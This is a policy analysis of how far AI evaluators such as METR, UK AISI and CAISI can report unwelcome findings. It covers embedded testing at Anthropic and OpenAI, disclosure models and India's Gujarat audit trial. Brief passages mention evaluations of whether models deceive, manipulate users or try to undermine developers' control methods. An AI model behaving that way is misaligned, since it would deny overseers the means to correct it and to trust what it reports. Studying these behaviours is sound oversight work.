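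METR staff wrote in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that their need for good relations with companies had influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions, such as which removals to dispute. They sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. They also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

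METR's admission is unusually direct testimony about self-censorship by an AI evaluator, though the omissions were modest. Dropping a weak claim can be good science, but METR mentioned the practice while explaining the influence of its relationships with companies. This suggests that evaluators can struggle to separate caution from fear of giving offense. They might have kept an equally weak claim if it had flattered the company.

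METR has also published unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, it judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR released both the original and updated versions of its review and explained the differences, so readers could see what had changed during the exchange with Anthropic.

An October review shows that a company may not use its formal rights over what reviewers publish. The terms of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, let Anthropic veto publication and remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions after making minor changes in response to its comments. But they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had few secrets to reveal.

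### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access." Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and have access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, but it can still require METR to remove information in agreed categories, and Anthropic decides what falls within them.

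The first of two assessments METR published on November 5 estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment.

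Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the removed information could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that removals had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew that evidence was missing but couldn't check METR's reasoning.

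In the second assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Although Anthropic could no longer veto METR's findings in November, it removed far more passages than in the October review, because METR had seen much more confidential material. Counting missing passages is therefore a misleading way to judge candor, since it would make METR look freer under the old terms. The same problem affects comparisons of government evaluators, because one with poor access may publish everything it knows and still tell the public very little.

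Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of bank examiners who work inside a bank. Gyges (2026) rejected the idea in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* a month before the company announced the terms, arguing that METR was too small and too closely tied to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shared a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside.

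The November assessments count against the view that METR would only endorse Anthropic's conclusions. They don't resolve the objection that Anthropic could revoke its evaluators' access. A bank can't send its government examiners home, and nobody yet knows how Anthropic would respond to a finding that threatened a profitable release. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

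### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced a similar program on November 16 with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives each organization a defined subject. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The program's rules also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

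Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align or control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes a right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of this work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week project to review the company's internal tests for behaviors such as deception and manipulation.

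In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

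Apollo soon used its right to discuss the limits on its access, saying by December 4 that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The restrictions might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If Apollo later reports that it found no clear problem, readers will know that restricted access may be the reason. If Apollo had no right to disclose the restrictions, an honest but inconclusive report could reassure people more than the evidence justified.

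Government testers can miss risks if they receive only a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught some recent incidents, which began much earlier in development. A model's risk can also depend on how the company monitors it, which a tester can't learn from the model alone.

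### Who controls access and publication

The table compares the known terms. "Not known" means that the public record described here doesn't settle the point.

| Evaluator | Who may veto publication | Who may redact | Who may delay | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four-company pilot | No company | Each company, for its confidential information | Not known; companies received a week's notice | Each company, silently, until it approved disclosures |
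| METR, October review of Anthropic's report | Anthropic | Anthropic, any part | Not known | Not known |
| METR inside Anthropic | Nobody | Anthropic, for sensitive information | Not known | Anthropic, according to Gyges |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Not known; they publish independently | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI may request a delay | Not known; at least two pilots have fixed lengths |
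| UK AISI | Developers' rights not known | Developers' rights not known; the institute withholds proprietary and security information | Not known | The developer |
| CAISI | Developers' rights not known; the White House reportedly halted public reviews | Not known | Not known | The developer |

The nonprofits' terms are clearer than those of the two government evaluators. A reader can find out that Anthropic removed evidence from a METR assessment, but not whether a developer asked CAISI or UK AISI to remove something. The governments could publish equivalent terms without revealing any test results.

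Nonprofits still depend on companies choosing to invite them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, with funding from an optional industry fee. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their next assignment after criticizing a developer. The federation favors this partly because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But because the fee would be optional, the system would still depend on companies choosing to join.

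### Why UK AISI publishes more

CAISI's dependence on voluntary access can't by itself explain its silence about American models. UK AISI depends on some of the same companies and has published results for their models. METR depends on them even more heavily and has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Evaluators can therefore report at least some unwelcome findings without a legal right of access to the models.

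Politics is a plausible explanation for the difference, especially given the reported White House order in June. UK AISI's greater size may also contribute, and its secrecy rules may differ from CAISI's. A flaw that UK AISI sends to a company for the system card might go into a classified process at CAISI.

Most leading AI companies are American, so a bad result for one of them may embarrass the US government more than the British government. But Britain also has something to lose, because it has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and wants investment from AI companies. A damaging finding about Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be a better test of the British institute's independence.

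CAISI's own history is more informative than the difference in size. In late 2024 it published joint reports with UK AISI on American models, so a small staff and voluntary access did not make publication impossible. Since then the administration, the agreements and the leadership have all changed, and ABC News reports that staff have left. Because these changes overlap, the comparison over time supports a political explanation but cannot separate it from other explanations.

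An evaluator can keep publishing its findings under a temporary head, as UK AISI did. While Beaumont was interim director, it published its trends report, its results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3. But Beaumont could return to GCHQ, and so had less to fear from an angry minister than an acting head with no other job to return to.

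## Why an insecure agency might stay silent or speak out

A safe job to return to, like Beaumont's at GCHQ, is only one influence on whether officials are candid. Political scientists, lawyers and economists have identified other reasons for officials to speak out or keep quiet. Most of them studied regulators, government departments or companies, so their theories need some adjustment to fit an AI evaluator with few formal powers.

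### Reputation with several audiences

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed the main theory of how agencies protect their reputations. In *Reputation and Public Administration*, Carpenter and Krause (2012) define an organization's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by a network of audiences. An AI evaluator's audiences include ministers, legislators, developers, scientists, foreign partners and the public, and a report that impresses scientists may annoy a minister.

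Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes four sides of reputation in his review of this research (Maor, in *Taking Stock*). The right-hand column applies them to AI evaluators.

| Side of reputation | What audiences ask | What could damage it at an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Does the agency do its job? | Missing a flaw that later causes harm |
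| Moral | Does it protect the people it serves? | Leaving hospitals unaware of a danger it knew about |
| Technical | Does it have the necessary skills? | Publishing a result that other experts can't reproduce |
| Procedural | Does it follow accepted rules? | Revealing a company's secrets in breach of an agreement |

An agency often can't protect all four kinds of reputation at once. In the invented hospital case, a prompt public warning would help the evaluator's moral reputation, but the developer might accuse it of breaking a promise of confidentiality. Officials have to decide which audience's disapproval would hurt most. Maor quotes Carpenter's advice for explaining a regulator's behavior: "look at the audience, and look at the threats."

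Carpenter also emphasizes uniqueness, an agency's ability to show that it provides something no other agency can. Politicians who punish an irreplaceable agency lose its services and may anger the people who rely on it. CAISI's claim to be irreplaceable weakened in June 2026, when the president's order put other agencies in charge of classified testing.

An agency with few supporters outside government has a strong reason to please the politicians who fund it, and keeping quiet about a bad result is an easy way to do so. An agency that scientists and companies respect for its technical skill has more allies, but it also has more to lose if someone catches it hiding a result. Experts who learn of one missing finding may start to doubt the reports it did publish. That doubt would be especially damaging to an evaluator whose only source of influence is its technical reputation.

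CAISI fits both descriptions. Its budget and legal position are weak, but its usefulness depends on technical credibility. Under reputation theory, it therefore has reasons both to publish and to stay silent, so a researcher could use the theory to explain either choice afterwards. The theory is testable only if the researcher specifies in advance which audience poses the greater threat and how likely outsiders are to discover a hidden result.

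### Strategic silence

Agencies sometimes say nothing because they expect an issue to fade if they don't draw attention to it. Maor calls this strategic silence, a passive way of avoiding blame. Maor, Gilad and Bloom (2013), in *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence*, found that Israel's banking regulator tended to ignore criticism on subjects where its reputation was strong and to respond on subjects where its reputation was weaker.

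An agency may stay silent because it is confident rather than afraid. The theory of strategic silence explains how officials think about attention, but it was not designed to explain why they would suppress their own findings. A regulator that ignores a hostile newspaper column isn't hiding anything, since readers can already see the criticism, but an evaluator that withholds a test result keeps people from learning it.

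Maor also warns that political pressure may cause an agency's silence, so researchers should check for it before calling the silence strategic. To keep an organization quiet, managers have to centralize communication, write rules about what staff may not discuss, encourage compliance and punish breaches, all of which tends to produce memos and emails. If investigators with full access found no such records, it would be more likely that individual officials were being cautious or that staff already shared their leader's aims.

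Officials can also choose how clearly to speak. Maor cites research finding that US Federal Reserve officials made their public signals clearer or vaguer as political and economic conditions changed. An AI evaluator could do the same, as with the vague wording in the hospital example.

### What an acting head stands to lose

A permanent appointee to a senior US post usually arrives with the public support of the president who nominated them and the Senate that confirmed them. An acting official lacks this support. *Actings* (O'Connell, 2020) reports that the federal firearms bureau, which acting heads had mostly led for two decades, had been unable to increase its number of agents since 1986. A former agent said none of those heads had the clout to argue for more.

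Weak standing also makes it harder to defend an unwelcome finding. Inspectors general are a close comparison because they investigate and report waste and misconduct inside their own government departments. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, told Congress that acting inspectors general were less able to push back when someone threatened their independence.

Acting inspectors general often return to their old jobs, which can mean working again for the people they investigated. An old job therefore protects an official only if the people angered by a finding don't control it. Beaumont came from a different organization. The post at NIST gives Raman, CAISI's acting head, less protection because the Commerce secretary oversees both bodies.

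An acting head who wants the permanent job has another reason for caution. O'Connell notes that a temporary post can serve as an audition, which may push officials to curry favor with the senators who will vote on them. The Commerce Department fills CAISI's top post without a Senate vote, so an ambitious acting director would need to impress the department and the White House instead. A permanent director also lacks the Senate's backing, so the difference between acting and permanent heads may be smaller at CAISI than in the agencies that legal scholars usually study.

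Some presidents value this dependence. In early 2019 an administration official told reporters that President Trump believed acting status made cabinet secretaries more "responsive." *The Permissibility of Acting Officials* (Mendelson, 2020) points out that this can serve democracy in one respect, because voters elected the president they follow. That argument applies to policy, such as how strictly to regulate AI, but not to factual findings, such as whether a model broke into a simulated network in six of ten attempts.

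A short stay in office can discourage acting heads from starting difficult projects. O'Connell (2025) suggests that they avoid big initiatives because they lack the standing to propose them or expect a permanent successor to have other plans. An acting head of an AI evaluator might likewise leave a long dispute with a developer to the next director. If an omission took years to emerge, the acting head would also be gone by the time anyone asked about it.

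But someone who expects to leave soon has less to fear from dismissal. Sally Yates, a deputy attorney general under President Obama, stayed on as acting attorney general in January 2017, planning to serve only until the Senate confirmed a successor. She refused to defend President Trump's order barring entry from several mainly Muslim countries, and he fired her. Her refusal was almost certain to get her fired, but she lost only a few weeks in the post.

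O'Connell gives other examples of outspoken temporary leaders. Chuck Rosenberg, who ran the Drug Enforcement Administration for years as acting head, became known for opposing his superiors in the White House and the Justice Department. After President Trump criticized London's mayor following a terrorist attack there in June 2017, the career diplomat temporarily in charge of the US embassy publicly praised the mayor.

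A vacancy can also remove the person who would have told staff to keep quiet. O'Connell cites a December 2017 Washington Post article reporting that scientists at two agencies without confirmed leaders were still talking freely about climate change. That evidence is anecdotal, but it shows why a missing leader doesn't necessarily make an agency less candid.

Career experts may also understand the findings better. *The Uncertain Effects of Senate Confirmation Delays in the Agencies* (Mendelson, 2015) argues that senior civil servants who fill in can know more about carrying out an agency's work than political appointees do. Mendelson later added that they may do well with technical problems but can face difficulty when they disagree with the president and must make choices about values or priorities. The head of an AI evaluator has to make both technical judgments, such as whether a test was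 sound, and choices about values or priorities, such as whether to publish the result over the White House's objections.

### A simple model of the decision to publish

The following model illustrates how these incentives interact. Its numbers are invented and measure costs and benefits in arbitrary points. Suppose an evaluator has found a serious flaw in an American model and must choose between publishing the finding and hiding it. It publishes when:

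**b + qC > rL + aA**

The left side is the benefit of publishing the finding plus the expected loss the agency avoids by not hiding it. The right side is the expected loss from angering politicians and the developer.

| Term | Meaning | Secure agency | Insecure agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | Benefit of publishing | 4 | 4 |
| q | Chance that someone exposes a hidden finding | 30% | 30% |
| C | Cost of exposure | 20 | 20 |
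| r | Chance that politicians punish publication | 5% | 30% |
| L | Cost of that punishment | 40 | 40 |
| a | Chance that publishing ends the agency's access to models | 10% | 10% |
| A | Value of that access | 30 | 30 |
| b + qC | Total in favor of publishing | 10 | 10 |
| rL + aA | Total against publishing | 5 | 15 |

The two agencies have the same finding, skills and relationship with the developer. The secure one publishes and the insecure one does not, solely because the insecure one faces a higher chance of political punishment.

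In this model, with the other numbers unchanged, the agency publishes if the chance of punishment is below 17.5% and stays silent if it is higher. A rise from 5% to 15% would not change its decision, but a rise from 15% to 20% would. A study finding that moderate political pressure makes no difference would therefore not prove that severe pressure is harmless.

The insecure agency would publish if the chance of exposure rose above 55%. That could happen if a foreign partner had the same results, or if other researchers could easily repeat the test. Joint testing by the American and British institutes may therefore protect candor even if neither gains legal independence, because each knows what the other found.

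A legal right to test models would reduce the chance of losing access to zero. The insecure agency's total against publishing would fall from 15 to 12, still more than 10, so it would stay silent. Protecting its head from dismissal would help more in this example. The legal right would help more if the secure agency faced a 30% chance of losing access. Its total against publishing would then be 11, and it would hide the finding even though it had little to fear from politicians.

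An acting head may weigh the same finding differently, because a short term in office reduces both the fear of punishment for publishing and the fear of being caught hiding something. If the head of the insecure agency has a safe job elsewhere, political punishment might count for 15 points instead of 40. The total against publishing then falls to 7.5, so the head publishes. But if the head will probably have left before anyone discovers an omission, exposure might count for 5 points instead of 20. The total in favor of publishing is then only 5.5, so the head stays silent.

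Officials can also publish a milder, vaguely worded report. Suppose this gives the insecure agency half the benefit of full publication, and lowers the chances of punishment and exposure to 10% each and the chance of losing access to 5%. The milder report would then leave the agency 5.5 points worse off, compared with 6 for silence and 11 for full publication. An insecure agency may therefore publish as often as a secure one and still be less candid.

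The model leaves out disagreements inside the agency, where a tester may want to publish and a director may not. It also treats the terms as independent, although a more serious finding would probably raise the benefit of publishing, the damage from exposure and the chance of punishment together. Finally, it covers only cases where officials can choose whether to publish. If a superior forbids publication, as the White House reportedly did in June 2026, staff can only obey, object or leak.

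### What an observer should infer from silence

If outsiders always assumed the worst when an evaluator published nothing, silence would not protect anyone. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows when that assumption is reasonable, using a model of a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't lie about them. If sharing information costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the missing information is very bad, so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

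Suppose four companies have models with safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and customers know the scores but not which company has which. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each model has the average score of 60, so the companies with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. Customers then assume an average of 40 for the other two, so the company with 50 publishes as well. Customers can then infer that the remaining company's model scored 30, even if it stays silent.

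This process can fail if outsiders don't know whether there is anything to reveal. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) studied why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not help competitors. One explanation is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. AI evaluators create the same uncertainty when they don't announce which models they have tested.

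Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models and 30 have troubling flaws. It publishes half of the troubling results and 90% of the clean ones, so it withholds 15 troubling results and 7 clean ones. If an observer knows that the evaluator tested a particular model and published nothing, the chance that the result was troubling is 15 out of 22, or 68%, compared with 30% across all the models tested.

Now suppose there are another 100 similar models that the evaluator never tested, and the observer can't tell which ones they are. Thirty of those also have troubling flaws. There are now 122 models without a published result, and 45 of them have troubling flaws, so the chance that any one of them does is only 37%. An evaluator could make its silence much more informative just by publishing a list of the models it had tested.

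Under a blanket ban, the evaluator withholds all 100 results. The chance that any given result is troubling stays at 30%, so the public learns nothing about a particular model from the evaluator's silence. The public also loses the 15 warnings and 63 reassuring results that the evaluator would otherwise have published.

| What the observer knows | Chance that a model with no published result is troubling |
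|---|---|
| The evaluator tested it and publishes selectively | 68% |
| The evaluator publishes selectively and tested only half of all models | 37% |
| A blanket ban applies, for reasons unrelated to the results | 30% |
| Officials were twice as likely to impose the ban after a troubling result | 46% |

The last row shows the case where a ban is a response to bad news. Troubling models are still 30% of the total, but a ban is more likely to follow one of them, so the chance that a model is troubling, given a ban, rises to 46%. No account connects the June 2026 halt to a particular result, so 30% is the better comparison for now. It would be a mistake to treat each missing CAISI report from that period as a sign of a hidden flaw.

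In practice, people may not be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. The first player usually disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many second players were not skeptical enough of this silence unless they received repeated feedback. People who follow AI testing rarely get such feedback, because they may never learn whether an unpublished result was good or bad. An evaluator that hides a flaw may therefore lose less by staying silent than Milgrom's theory suggests.

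Political interference can also make published results less convincing. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) describes a head of state who wants a company to invest and asks the central bank to report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The company invests two units if it is at least 75% sure the economy is good, none if it is at least 75% sure the economy is bad, and one unit otherwise.

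If the company knows that the bank is independent, the leader can ask for a report that is right only three-quarters of the time, and the company invests 1.5 units on average. If there is a one-in-three chance that the leader will secretly replace the report, the company no longer trusts good news from a report that inaccurate. The leader then does best by asking for a completely accurate report, and average investment falls to 1.33 units. If the chance of interference rises even slightly above one-third, good news can't persuade the company to invest two units, so it invests one unit whatever the bank reports.

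A government that wants people to believe its AI evaluator's reassurances therefore has a selfish reason to let it publish bad news. A small loss of independence can also cause a sudden loss of trust. But the company in this model knows how likely interference is, and the public doesn't know how likely it is at CAISI, so some people may keep trusting altered reports while others may dismiss accurate ones.

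### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation for silence implies that reports would change after some events but not others. Researchers can look for these patterns without knowing what officials were thinking.

| Main cause of silence | Reports should change when | Reports should stay the same when |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of politicians | Politicians dismiss an official or threaten a budget, even if the agency has a permanent head | A law gives the agency a right of access |
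| An acting head's ambition | The head gets the permanent job or stops seeking it | A career official with no interest in the job fills in |
| An acting head's short stay | A permanent head arrives | Politicians change their minds about a finding |
| Dependence on developers | The agency gains a legal right of access | The government changes but the access agreements do not |
| Concern for technical reputation | Outsiders become able to repeat the tests | The head changes but the staff and methods do not |
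| An order not to publish | The order begins or ends, for clean and troubling results alike | A new test produces better or worse scores |

Researchers can't separate most of these causes by studying reports on downloadable Chinese models. They would learn more by comparing reports on American models from before and after a change in political pressure, provided the access agreements stayed the same. They would need to count the reports and compare their wording with the test scores.

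## Experiments on dependent auditors and on public reaction to acting heads

CAISI's record can't show which of several overlapping changes affected its reports. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different rules. No known experiment has done this with AI evaluators, but one did with pollution auditors in India who depended on factories for their income.

### The audit trial in Gujarat

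In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited in three seasons to measure air and water pollution. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so auditors with a reputation for leniency could expect more business.

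Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements and made up the results.

The trial covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Each plant under the new rules got a randomly assigned auditor and could not choose another. A central fund that the researchers had raised for the study paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.

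In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers used the colleges' readings as the measure of true pollution. College staff tested for the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, using the same methods, typically 10 days after the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, they also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. They did not warn the auditors or send these results to the regulator. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings in both groups.

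Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same group of plants.

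In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules. The new rules therefore did not work by attracting more honest auditors. An organization's candor can depend on its position in a particular case, even if its staff and skills stay the same.

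About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extreme plants also affected the average, and the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

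Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because the regulator mostly punished extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution was only slightly over the limit. Accurate reports changed the behavior of plants whose operators expected punishment, so an AI evaluator that can't punish anyone should not expect the same effect from candor alone.

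Gujarat later adopted the main changes. The regulator's revised scheme of January 2015 cited the trial and called for random assignment, fixed fees and expert rechecks, according to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms*.

### Which rule made auditors more honest

The trial shows that the four new rules worked as a package, but not how much each one contributed, because one group of plants got all four and the other got none. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small for reliable estimates.

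Some of the rules would also have had little effect on their own. A fixed fee would not stop plants from looking for a lenient auditor if they could still choose one. Higher pay without checks would let auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Repeat measurements might expose an auditor, but auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants hired them.

Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, and reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations in the group under the new rules, relative to the other group. This timing suggests that the bonuses made reports more accurate, but the researchers had not randomly chosen who received them. Something else that affected only this group at the start of the second year could have caused the increase.

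A reform in Italy gives better evidence about who should choose the auditor. In 2011 Italy began assigning auditors to municipalities at random instead of letting mayors appoint them. The change reached municipalities at different times, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare those that had switched with those that had not. Municipal budgets and debt repayments improved after the switch, especially where the risk of mayors controlling their auditors had been highest.

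The effect was also larger when auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli suggests that reducing auditors' bias may also reduce their information, since an auditor who doesn't know the mayor may know less about the town. METR faced a similar choice when it moved staff into Anthropic's offices, where they learned more but became more dependent on the company. The Italian study measured the state of municipal finances, though, not whether the auditors' reports were accurate.

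### How far the trial applies to AI

A government AI evaluator could lose access to developers' models by offending them, much as the Gujarat auditors could lose fees by offending their clients. METR's admission about its relations with companies suggests that dependence on access can create similar pressure, though nobody has measured whether it is as strong.

The remedies carry over less easily, as this comparison shows.

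| Rule in Gujarat | Why it could help there | Nearest equivalent for a government AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A plant could not replace an auditor after a bad report | A law that stops developers from refusing a test |
| Fixed pay from a central fund | Pay did not depend on pleasing the plant | Public funding, which CAISI and UK AISI already have |
| Repeat measurements | Auditors knew that someone might expose a false reading | A second evaluator tests the same version of the model |
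| Pay for accuracy | Auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat ones | Rewards for staff, if experts could agree on the correct result |

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because the law required audits. A plant that failed to submit one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, though about 30% of plants in the trial still submitted none in a given year. If plants could have lawfully refused audits, as developers can refuse evaluation by CAISI, the worst polluters might have rejected any auditor they had not chosen.

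Public funding protects an evaluator from pressure by developers but exposes it to pressure from politicians, which the trial didn't test. The regulator had helped to design the new rules and wanted accurate reports, and the researchers controlled the fund that paid the auditors. The results therefore provide little evidence about an evaluator whose own government might prefer not to hear or publish a bad result.

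Repeat measurements raise the hardest problem. Pollution varies from day to day, but the colleges could measure the same substance at the same outlet with the same equipment. AI test results depend more on how the tester works. If one team finds a way around a model's safeguards in six hours and another reports finding none in the same time, the second team may be less skilled, less lucky or less honest. The developer may also have changed the model between the two tests.

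Small samples make this problem worse. In the invented hospital case, the model broke into the simulated network in six of ten attempts. Suppose a second team repeats the test and the model succeeds in three of ten. Even if the true success rate were 45% for both teams, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Duflo and colleagues could detect false reporting because they had more than 1,100 pairs of readings, and CAISI has tested far fewer models than that.

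Checks are still possible for some AI tests. Another laboratory can rerun an automated question set on a model with published weights, and two governments can separately test the same version of an unreleased model and then compare results. But these checks are hardest to arrange for unreleased American models, where CAISI depends most on the developer.

### Whether the public punishes presidents for acting officials

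Voters could protect an evaluator from one kind of insecurity if they disliked acting heads enough to make presidents fill vacant posts. *Acting(s) without consequence* (Miller and Piper, 2024) tested this idea in three survey experiments about President Biden. About 3,100 Americans took part in the first two, in July 2021, split about evenly between them, and about 1,170 in the third, in February 2023.

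The researchers randomly gave participants one of three versions of a realistic news story. The first did not mention acting officials. The second identified the officials as acting, and the third also explained how the lack of permanent leaders could harm the government's work.

| Experiment | Subject of the story | Effect on views of Biden | Effect on views of the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive branch | Biden's progress in filling senior posts | None detected | None detected |
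| Food and Drug Administration | An acting commissioner approved a disputed Alzheimer's drug | None detected | None detected |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A system failure grounded flights under an acting administrator | None detected | Negative, but only with the explanation of possible harm |

In the aviation experiment, participants who read the explanation were 11 percentage points less likely to approve of the acting administrator and 18 points less likely to approve of how the agency handled the failure. They also rated the agency as less competent and less legitimate. The word "acting" alone made no detectable difference. Participants did not detectably blame Biden more for using acting officials, even if they were outside his party.

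These results don't prove that presidents lose no public support. If the three groups in the aviation experiment were equal in size, each had about 390 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a five-point change in Biden's approval. The explanation in that experiment also mentioned that Biden had nominated a permanent administrator whom the Senate had not confirmed, which gave participants a reason to blame the Senate. But participants in the drug experiment read that Biden had not nominated anyone, and they did not detectably punish him either.

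It is also unclear how much of the damage to the aviation agency came from its leader's acting status. As in Gujarat, two things changed at once, since the explanation also included criticism of the agency's ability to do its work. Miller and Piper left out a group that would have read similar criticism of an agency with a permanent head, because the criticism concerned the effects of acting leadership.

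Public pressure to fill CAISI's top post is likely to be weaker still. Few voters have heard of the office, and because the Senate doesn't vote on the post, an acting director doesn't bypass it. Newspapers also rarely describe acting appointments as improper. Miller and Piper found that only 3% of the 23,050 articles in major American newspapers that mentioned acting officials between 1980 and 2022 presented their use as contrary to the rule of law.

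The aviation result suggests that if CAISI missed a dangerous flaw under an acting director, the public would blame CAISI more than the president who left the post unfilled. A president who wanted to weaken an agency might welcome the damage to its reputation. Congress, AI companies and CAISI's own staff may therefore have more influence over the vacancy than voters do. None of the three experiments tested whether acting heads report bad news less candidly.

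### Whether officials speak up under threat

Experiments on officials' willingness to speak bear more directly on candor, but none of the available ones tests government scientists deciding whether to publish a technical finding.

The largest experiment on resistance to political superiors took place in Brazil in 2023, the year after Jair Bolsonaro lost the presidency. In *The Organizational Dynamics of Bureaucratic Resistance to Undemocratic Pressures*, Costa Silveira, Lotta and colleagues asked 2,481 federal civil servants how they would respond to undemocratic demands from their political superiors. The researchers randomly varied features of the imagined workplace, including support from colleagues, ties to professional associations, the agency's expertise and ways to raise concerns. Each person gave six judgments, for a total of 14,886.

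Civil servants were more willing to resist openly when they had support from colleagues and professional associations and a credible way to raise concerns. They were less willing to resist quietly when colleagues disagreed with them. Similarly, an AI tester ordered to soften a result might be more likely to object if other testers agreed with them and a trustworthy official outside the chain of command would hear the complaint.

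However, the civil servants risked nothing by giving a brave answer. Stanford Social Innovation Review reported that the researchers sent 296,048 invitations, so fewer than 1% of recipients completed the survey. People who cared strongly about resisting political pressure may have been more likely to reply. An undemocratic demand is also easier to recognize as wrong than a request to run one more round of tests.

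An experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors, who check for fraud and other problems inside their own companies, had a less encouraging result. The auditors felt more personally threatened when reporting a high risk of fraud to the board's audit committee than when reporting it to management. They also gave lower estimates of the risk when reporting to the committee, though companies use this reporting line to make auditors more independent. A direct line from CAISI's testers to Congress might likewise make the testers more cautious about reporting risks, unless they also had protection from their superiors.

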